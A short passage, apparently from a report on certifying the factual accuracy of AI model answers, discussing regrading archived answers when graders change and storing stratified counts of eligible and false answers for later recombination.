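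When a grader changes, the certifier can regrade the old answers. Williams and colleagues recalculated GPT-5's scores on OpenAI's difficult test prompts because the company had changed its graders since GPT-5's launch. A certifier would have to keep a sample of past answers and the evidence it used to check them, since web pages disappear. Some users will delete their conversations or withdraw consent, so the archive will shrink and may become less representative.

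The certifier can store counts more easily than conversations. It should record the number of eligible and false answers for narrow strata, such as German-language API answers without search, even if the current certificate doesn't need that much detail. It can later combine these counts to match the surfaces or languages in the new population, but it can't recover them from a total.
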